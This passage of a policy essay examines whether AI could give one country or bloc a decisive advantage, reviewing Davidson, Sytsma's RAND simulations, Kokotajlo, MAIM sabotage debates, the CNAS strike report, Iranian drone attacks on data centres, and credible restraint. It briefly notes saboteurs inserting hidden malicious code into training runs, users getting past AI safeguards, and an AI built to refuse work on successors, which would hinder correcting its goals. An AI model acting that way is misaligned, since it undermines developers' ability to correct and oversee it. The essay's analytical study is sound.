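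The United States and its allies could also act together. The shares Davidson gives for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. The bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left, since its share is 1.5%.

Early use of AI fits a future in which a group of rich countries pulls ahead better than one in which a single country does. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used its AI 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, and people in Canada 2.9 times as much. Neither country leads in building AI, so a country can evidently adopt the technology without having developed it. Anthropic also warned that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up.

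China might even gain on the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated the two economies under different assumptions about what AI can do. When AI only helped human workers, the United States stayed ahead because its workers and companies were already more productive. When AI could work independently, China narrowed the gap by rapidly multiplying its AI agents. The simulation gave both countries the same share of AI resources, which favors China because it has a shortage of chips.

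Even a bloc with more than half of world output would depend on others for some goods. The United States cannot make the best chips without ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Davidson imagines that the United States grows past half of world output and then stops trading, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The United States would keep its majority share and could still outgrow the others. If its economy were doubling every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

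This reply depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it and the rest of the world lost only half, the two would have equal output, and the leader would have gained no advantage despite its large loss.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of technology between countries. The leader has to invent each new technology, while other countries can buy it, steal it or work out how it was made. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that already existed.

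AI spreads easily. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a problem, and included a graph of this effect. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

Private companies would have little reason to protect America's lead. An American company that sells robots to a German manufacturer keeps the profit, while the whole country shares the loss of that lead. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many sales that make Americans richer.

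Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are also outside the United States, and AI would be most valuable when combined with them. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and those robots would then build the next generation there. American companies might still collect most of the profits, buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy their products. Davidson does not rule these out, but expects a great deal of diffusion unless a government makes a large effort to stop it.

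He can imagine two groups making that effort. One is a small group that has seized power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The other, which he thinks is more likely, is an American-led bloc with wider export controls.

Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on how quickly others copy its advances compared with how quickly it makes new ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models copying as closing a fixed fraction of the gap between two countries each month. If that fraction is 5% and the leader's own research adds 1 unit to its lead each month, the lead stops growing at 20 units, because copying then removes as much as research adds. If research speeds up tenfold and the fraction stays at 5%, the limit rises to 200 units.

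The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects something like this to happen. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argues that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points since the industrial revolution. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead could be worth as much as those 30 years. If it made progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months could be enough.

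Kokotajlo thinks a project could keep its secrets for that long, because spies and careless employees would still leak them at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leading project could also use everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own, so it would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance at 30% or more that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way.

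This argument is strongest if rivals have only human engineers. If Germany had AI almost as good as America's, it could take apart an American robot and redesign it much faster than people could. China's best open models are about three months behind the frontier, so its engineers would probably have capable help even if the leader withheld its own best AI.

A country with a short lead in AI also has to use it to build factories before the lead ends. Suppose the United States starts with 25% of world output and no other economy grows. A three-month lead would raise its share to about 28% if its output doubled every year, and to about 73% if its output doubled every month. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, though he now thinks much faster doubling is more plausible once AI has spent some time improving itself.

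Factories are also harder to hide than research. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI project leaks much less than a whole economy does. That may be true, but a country trying to outgrow the world needs a whole economy.

### The danger to the leader's own partners

Members of a bloc that outgrows everyone else could later be outgrown by some of their fellow members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join.

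Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He gives more weight to a shared belief in democracy, which could unite the bloc against dictatorships without giving any part of it a reason to leave. A single country would face less risk, because its government could stop one part from breaking away.

The reply about democracy is less convincing for small allies that control something essential. The Netherlands, for example, would lose its bargaining power once American AI could design better chipmaking machines than ASML's. Its government might want firm guarantees before helping America reach that point.

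### What the RAND simulations found

RAND's model of two competing blocs is the work of the economist Tobias Sytsma. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware, and adds a gap in other capital when investment adjusts slowly. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the model reduces to two equations:

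change in the quality gap = −a × quality gap + b × use gap

change in the use gap = c × quality gap − d × use gap

Here a measures how quickly the follower catches up in quality, and d measures how quickly it catches up in use. Parameter b measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. As long as a and d are positive, the gaps grow if b × c is greater than a × d.

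In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a and d are both 0.2 and b and c are both 0.9. Learning and use reinforce each other strongly (bc is 0.81, while ad is 0.04), so the leader pulls away even though the follower is good at copying. In another scenario, a and d are both 0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The follower catches up because bc (0.005) is less than ad (0.0625). If AI improves itself, a can become negative, and a lead in quality then grows even without wider use.

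A chip shortage slows the leader at first by limiting how much AI it can use. But the leader may earn enough from its AI to buy chips faster than its rival can. The shortage then protects the leader's advantage, which can keep growing even if AI technology spreads fairly freely.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and a wide range of values for everything else. In about 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the two blocs moved back towards equality. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

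These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The model drew the effect of a quality gap on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and AI improves itself whenever this number is positive. About 62% of the runs therefore started with self-improving AI. Of the runs that produced a hundredfold lead, 96% had self-improving AI. Such a lead was possible but unusual without it, occurring in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs that lacked it, or about 5%.

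A hundredfold lead also takes years to reach. A shorter article by Sytsma with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. One response was to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of hardware. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Persuading other countries not to use the leader's AI was much less effective. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later. The model does not cover how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would restrict the leader's hardware supply.

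The study also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, that people keep control of AI, that the two blocs do not trade goods, and that there are no other countries that could change sides. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance does not by itself mean the leader can force others to obey.

### Claiming resources in space

A country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that built enough solar collectors in space could increase its energy supply perhaps a billionfold, if it did not run out of materials.

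Davidson thinks these resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries can eventually catch up technologically once it runs out of things to invent. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, they will have little left to build with. *How to Make the Future Better* similarly suggests that such a country could dominate others without military action.

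It is less clear that space could create a lead in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, leaving its relative position unchanged. It would gain more if the first arrivals could use what they found to build more machines and claim everything else. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first country to start building a swarm of collectors around the Sun would have a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage, unless AGI had already settled the matter. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all contest plausible but uncertain.

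The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers some protection by forbidding countries from claiming territory in space. But Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, points out that a state keeps authority over its companies and their property there. A country might therefore control an asteroid in practice by filling it with its own mining machines. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) describes a dispute over whether even commercial use of resources in space breaks the treaty, and warns that a multinational company might get around the rules. Other governments would also see the rockets leaving, and could object or try to stop them while most of the industry behind the project was still on Earth.

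### Whether this route would be peaceful

Davidson leaves out military intervention and also relies on stopping technology from spreading to other countries, which is coercive unless the excluded countries agree to it. A government can refuse to sell its own robots without threatening anyone, but to prevent a rival from getting robots elsewhere, it would also have to control what Germany and Brazil sell and punish companies that disobeyed. The excluded countries could respond by withholding minerals and machine parts that the leading country needed.

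This could remain economic coercion. The follower would also grow richer, as the smaller country does in the table, and the leader could afford to share some of its gains. A government that cared mainly about its people's incomes might accept this.

A government worried about its independence would look at its share of world output instead. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. In the table, the larger country's share rises by 26 percentage points over 30 years, then by another 12 in the next three. The slow rise leaves plenty of time for bargaining, but the sudden one at the end is the kind of shift considered most dangerous in the bargaining model of war.

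Faster growth would also leave less time for decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the belief of Robert F. Kennedy, who helped handle the Cuban missile crisis, that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. If Sytsma's results are right, a follower would also have good reason to act before it was sure the leader was pulling away.

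Being much richer would not automatically let the leading country give orders to a nuclear power, as North Korea shows. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. But a larger economy does not always have a matching lead in technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, but American technology is not 90 years ahead.

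If nuclear deterrence survives, one country might outgrow the others peacefully and still be unable to make them give up their own AI. If its growth would eventually undermine that deterrence, the other countries would have reason to intervene first.

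## Whether rivals would really attack an AI programme

A government with good reason to stop a rival's AI programme may still decide not to attack it, because the attack might fail or start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. A RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concluded that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is "low in absolute terms". Patell and Guest placed the study at the low end of the published estimates of this risk.

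### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash did not try to predict whether AGI will arrive. They assumed that rapid progress continues and asked how it would affect international stability. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables, which are roughly these:

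1. how the state expects the balance of power to change
2. how well the available ways of stopping the rival would work
3. what each of them would cost
4. whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway

AGI could be unusually dangerous because of the expected change in power between states. Rivals are most likely to attack if their leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If companies and armed forces take years to put AI to use, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight.

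If AGI needs a few enormous data centres, an attacker might be able to stop its development by destroying them. The RAND study therefore recommends spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that no small group of targets is essential.

The risk to the attacker varies greatly with the method. Corrupting a training run might carry very little risk if nobody could trace it, whereas if China fired missiles at Virginia, it could lose its own cities to retaliation.

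A state may also think it will have to fight its rival eventually, or that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands. A Chinese government that expected a war over Taiwan within five years would have less to lose by starting one now than a government that expected peace.

The bargaining model of war already includes the shift in power and what each side would lose by fighting. The RAND framework adds the possibility that the attack fails, which is a strong reason for restraint. The RAND study suggests that leaders might risk an attack only if they believed that AGI would put their country permanently at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy it, and that force could prevent this without leading to a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of this.

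Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual warning, in which the laggard attacks the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do and could use it to plan the attack, while a laggard would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. If the finding is right, whether dominance leads to war depends heavily on how the dominant state treats others that are about to catch up. However, when the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, and China can already retaliate in ways the Soviet Union then could not.

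### Three premises about China

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided the prediction of an attack into parts and put a number on each. His analysis, which IAPS published, tests the claim behind MAIM, the proposed standoff in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. He assumes that the United States leads and China has to decide how to respond, and he gives three premises:

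1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power.
2. If so, China attacks or sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage, or sabotage itself, stops the United States from building superintelligence alone. The same figures also imply chances for the other outcomes, which he does not list:

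| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States presses on | 17% |

On these figures, China has a 42% chance of seriously disrupting American AI. This sounds much more alarming than RAND's conclusion but is compatible with it, because RAND estimated the chance of war, while Delaney counts any action that causes a long enough delay, including a cyberattack. War is most likely in the last row, but even there the two countries might sabotage each other for years without fighting openly. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them matter. If each premise had a probability of 50%, the chance of serious disruption would fall to 25%.

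The first premise requires China to see the danger coming. Chinese intelligence services are capable and American laboratories are poorly protected, so Delaney expects China to follow technical progress closely. But he thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs when an American company succeeds. Even if spies report what a laboratory has built, they may not be able to tell Beijing how it will affect the balance of power.

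Even a well-informed Chinese government might not expect to lose everything, because it could trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. Delaney considers whether tiny drones could block missile launchers with small explosions. He doubts they would disable every launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive.

The second premise covers very different kinds of attack. The mildest is a cyberattack on a training run or data centre. China could also secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection, or assassinate leading researchers. The more extreme options are conventional missiles, tactical nuclear weapons, and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics across the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

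China's main reason to attack would be that it could not trust a far stronger United States to respect its independence. Its main reasons to hold back would be fear of retaliation and the hope of catching up. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war. China might also expect to steal the leading model's parameters if American security stayed weak, although it would have fewer chips to run the model on.

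Russia can expect less than China from trying to catch up, and Delaney suggests that it may therefore have more reason to attack. This is easy to overlook when the debate is about the United States and China. Even if the American government completely reassured China, Russia could still be a threat.

The third premise concerns the American response. Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a deal that left both countries secure would meet most American aims. But a president might not want to look weak, or might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. A president could back down more easily if China limited its own AI too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cooperation becomes possible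 in a game-theory model of the race once the players take account of shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI.

### Objections to relying on sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM in March 2025, drew replies within weeks. Rendall and colleagues cite a commentary on it by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr among the conflicting views on whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. Delaney, himself a critic, collected the strongest objections from critics at RAND and elsewhere. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warned that confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules are much less clear.

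One objection is that AI improves gradually, so a rival would have no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike to respond to. Suppose the United States increases the computing power behind its largest training runs by 10% a month. After two years the runs would be almost ten times as large, but China would have had no obvious reason to attack in any particular month. It might keep waiting for clearer evidence until it was too late.

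Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never fire. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring, because NATO can see a plane cross a border, while China may not know what is running in an American data centre. The United States may also not know whether a failed training run was sabotage or an ordinary fault, and it will not be deterred by a warning it does not recognise.

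A company might also make an attack harder by training a model across many sites or moving its work into hardened underground halls. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, September 2025) that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. They also described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which would help saboteurs as well as spies. Their reply is good for now but less convincing over ten years, because a government that seriously feared an attack could spend far more on protection than a company does today.

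An attacker also has to consider how quickly its rival would recover. Suppose the United States doubles its stock of AI chips every year and keeps receiving new ones on schedule after an attack. The table compares its stock after the attack with what it would have had otherwise.

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to regain the original stock | Delay one year after the attack | Delay three years after the attack |
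|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 11 months | 10 months | 2 months |

The delay shrinks because the lost chips become a smaller part of the total. In practice, recovery would take longer if the attack also destroyed power stations or chip factories, or if companies had to wait for new buildings. But the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its best laboratory. If that laboratory had been using a third of the country's chips, it could continue at full speed even after the country lost two thirds of them.

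A ten-month delay would still be valuable to China, whose best models are about three months behind those of the United States. China could take the lead, at least until the Americans recovered or attacked Chinese data centres in return. A permanent standoff would be harder to achieve, because the attacker would have to keep destroying new data centres for as long as the other side built them, and it would be hard to call such attacks limited.

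Cyberattacks could have more lasting effects without destroying anything. China could insert hidden malicious code into a training run, or claim to have done so, and American commanders might then be unable to trust the model with military work. Since a decisive advantage would depend on using AI for military purposes, such doubts might matter more than the loss of some chips.

The critics' most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Data centres support the economy and the armed forces as well as AI research, so an attack meant only to slow research could look like the start of a war. Delaney also thinks that, although cyberattacks are already common, missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside what states now accept. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once governments understand what a rival could do with superintelligence. A state could then justify sabotage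 to its own citizens and to other countries as self-preservation.

They may be right about how governments would justify an attack, but the country attacked would still decide how to respond. If Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas, American leaders would probably care more about the attack than about China's reasons for it.

### Opposite advice about protecting data centres

MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to damage, while the RAND study recommends making them hard to damage. According to Delaney, a government that preferred the standoff would plan for attacks on rival projects and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what its laboratories were doing. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

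Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever military AI its adversaries developed. It would not try to win the race or restrict AI progress. They take the idea from the Cold War, when protecting nuclear forces against a first strike made the rivalry more stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter on AGI, also recommends resilience over threats of preventive attack, and adds mutual restraint and assurance.

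Protecting data centres may not make both sides safer in the way that protecting nuclear missiles does. An owner whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait before firing, but one whose data centre can survive an attack might go on to complete a system that could disarm the other side. The rival might therefore attack before the builders finished protecting the site. Protection is most likely to prevent war if rivals do not think the project will put them at its owner's mercy, or if they can protect their own forces too.

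### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a preventive war over it. But Rendall and colleagues warn that the same complacency could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. An attack is therefore more likely late in the race. By then, however, the American project might have spread to more sites or become able to defend itself. Beijing might get the evidence that would persuade it to attack only when an attack was less likely to succeed. Strikes on nuclear programmes have posed a similar problem, because they have been easiest to carry out when there was least justification for them.

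Uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can make leaders more or less willing to attack a rival's programme. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish listing of a study of geopolitical risks in the race to AGI, warns that not knowing what AGI could do might make the pressure to attack especially strong. But leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. A cautious government might wait and invest more in its own AI, while one that had already decided its rival was hostile might assume the worst.

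RAND has also run exercises simulating a crisis over AGI. In one, players debated what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, how seriously players considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on what advantage they thought the first state to reach AGI would have. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last. This supports the RAND framework's emphasis on beliefs about the shift in power, but it is weak evidence of what a real president would do, because the players' decisions put no one in danger.

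Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in these findings. Officials need to understand powerful AI to govern it, but those who believe in it most strongly may be the most willing to attack. AI companies and advocates of a race therefore take a risk when they tell governments that the winner will rule the world. If the claim is exaggerated, they could help start a war over an advantage no one would have gained, though staying silent would leave governments unprepared if it is true.

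One way out of this dilemma is to be specific about what AI can and cannot do. An official who learns that AGI could speed up research but probably could not find every missile submarine has a reason to take AI seriously without treating the race as a matter of survival.

### An American proposal to plan for strikes on China

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The usual warning is that China might attack the United States if the United States were ahead in AI. Stokes considered the reverse, in which China unexpectedly reached AGI first or came close to it.

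Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. It does not predict when AGI will arrive. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. Two of his nine recommendations are that officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

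The body of the report discusses violence more directly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's statement that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also considers sabotage by infiltrators and hackers, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

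Some coverage misreported a proposal to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the headline's instruction to Stokes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, described the report as suggesting strikes and called this a recommendation. Wilkins also wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, although the report only describes a hypothetical world in which it is close. But the coverage was right that Stokes wanted the government to take the option seriously. He included preventive attacks, made before China had AGI.

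Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, which might not always work. If so, the United States would have time to copy the Chinese system before it lost its independence. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. American officials could then have no clear point at which to act, the same problem that critics of MAIM see for China.

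The Chinese news site Guancha criticised the idea of striking Chinese data centres in an article whose title begins "utterly reckless", *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). It objected that Stokes was using an imagined technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and said that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly would poison the atmosphere. It also reported a warning from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes, it noted, had admitted that it had been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technology.

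This reaction is some evidence against the hope that a strike on a data centre would stay limited. Guancha does not speak for the Chinese government, but its article treats such a strike as close to open war. The CNAS report also shows how quickly an idea can enter ordinary policy debate, as Hendrycks and Khoja expected. The report is not evidence that the United States intends to attack. Governments plan for many wars they hope never to fight, although a rival that learns of the plans may not be reassured by this.

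### Iran's attacks on data centres in March 2026

Iran has already attacked data centres in a war. On 1 March 2026, in response to the American military operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

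The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable to fairly simple weapons. They also show that a government may see a commercial data centre as part of its enemy's war effort, which makes it harder to argue that private ownership will protect AI companies. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that security concerns have not fully deterred investors, and that money is still going into very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

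Iran, however, was already in a war and was not trying to stop the United States from reaching AGI. It had much less to lose by hitting another American target than China would have by starting a war. Most attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 also took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, so an attack on an AI programme may be more likely during an existing war than without warning in peacetime. Delaney similarly thinks that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

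The location of the Amazon facilities mattered too. Most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, and the Modern War Institute expects this to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. It warns that this protection may not be enough if a large share of the economy depends on a few dozen giant sites. If American companies build their most important data centres abroad, a rival could damage American AI without striking the United States itself, which would be less dangerous for the rival.

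## Whether a leading state can promise restraint and be believed

A rival may leave a leading state's AI programme alone because it fears that an attack would fail or start a ruinous war, or because it expects to survive the leader's success. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that they would survive. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' existence, even with AI that would make it easy to do so. What rivals fear most is what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to end their independence. Under this definition of restraint, the United States could keep building the most powerful AI it can and limit only what it does with that AI.

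The strategy is meant to serve American interests. A preventive war with China would do enormous harm to the United States even if it won, and giving up the option to dominate China could avoid that war at little sacrifice. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying harder to gain the ability to win a nuclear war.

Leaving AI to private companies would not be enough to reassure China. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power. An American promise of restraint would therefore have to cover what the government might do with the companies' systems.

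### Why a rival would doubt the promise

The commitment problem, in which a state that grows stronger has reason to break its earlier promises, is especially severe here. Patell and Guest divide it into two difficulties. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it after AI has transformed its economy and army. Suppose it agreed to forfeit $100 billion if it attacked another country. If AI then made its economy a hundred times larger, losing that sum would hurt about as much as losing $1 billion does now.

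The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a country's aims can change. The president who makes the promise will leave office, and officials who sincerely opposed domination may start to want it once it is within reach. Nobody has ever held this much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how someone would use it.

### Which costs make a promise believable

States often back their promises with something costly. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost described by the political scientist Kai Quek and ask whether each would make a promise credible if it came from a state about to gain a decisive advantage.

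A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. A president who publicly vowed never to use AI against another country's independence, for example, would lose the trust of voters and allies by breaking that vow. A state bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. When a government mobilises troops in a crisis, for example, it spends money it cannot get back.

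A state must also pay installment costs whatever it does, but it pays them later. Quek's example is the expense of running a nuclear base in an ally's territory after building it. With reducible costs, the state pays first and can recover some of the cost by acting as it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters gets some of its investment back if war comes, because fewer of its people die. To signal restraint, the United States would instead need to make a payment that it could recover by keeping the peace.

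A model in the paper's appendix shows why only some of these costs would work. In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States makes a promise backed by a cost, *m*, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive government would gain V_D from dominating the rival, while a restrained government would gain nothing.

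Suppose V_D is 100 and a preventive war would cost each side 30. An aggressive United States that already had the advantage would face these results:

| Backing for the promise | Result of breaking it | Result of keeping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 for breaking it (tying hands) | 40 | 0 | Break |
| Penalty of 120 for breaking it (tying hands) | −20 | 0 | Keep |
| 120 paid in either case (sunk or installment) | −20 | −120 | Break |
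| Deposit of 120, returned if it keeps the promise (reducible) | −20 | 0 | Keep |

The promise holds only if *m*, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as V_D, the gain from dominating. Otherwise an aggressive government does better by cheating. A sunk or installment cost never makes the promise hold, however large it is, because the government bears that cost whether or not it keeps its word and is still 100 better off if it dominates.

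Sunk costs can sometimes show what a state wants, since only a sincere state would pay them, but they don't work here either. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid a war that would cost it 30, whereas an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from domination. An aggressive government can therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, wait until it is strong, and then attack.

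If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, the United States would accept it to avoid a war, whether or not its government is aggressive. The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it can hold back because neither kind would break the promise. In one variation of the model, an aggressive government fears that the rival might catch up if the United States leaves its advantage unused. If it feared this more than a war, and the penalty was at least 130, it would refuse to make the promise. The rival would then know its aims and attack.

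The appendix also covers changes of government. If the rival would lose V_B by being dominated and *c* by going to war, it waits only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no more than *c* ÷ V_B. With a V_B of 100 and a *c* of 30, the limit is 30%. If each of the next four presidential elections had a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the overall chance would be about 34%, and the rival would attack. This limit matters only when the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government. A penalty of 120 would also deter new leaders, unless they valued domination more highly than the model assumes.

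A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have a downside, because ruling resentful countries by force is worse than being rich and admired. But they doubt that this alone would be enough.

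### Removing the ability to attack

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that could not design new weapons or plan devastating cyberattacks, or AI that could do these things but would refuse, even if the president asked.

Developers cannot yet do either reliably. Users often find ways to make AI systems do what their developers tried to prevent. A ban on weapons work would also miss much of the danger, because batteries and sensors that an AI helped to improve might also improve drone swarms. A ban wide enough to prevent this could block much useful science.

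An AI that respected the guarantee might still help build a successor that did not. In principle, each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But developers want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this arrangement would deliberately make that harder. A government could also use the same technique to make harmful principles permanent.

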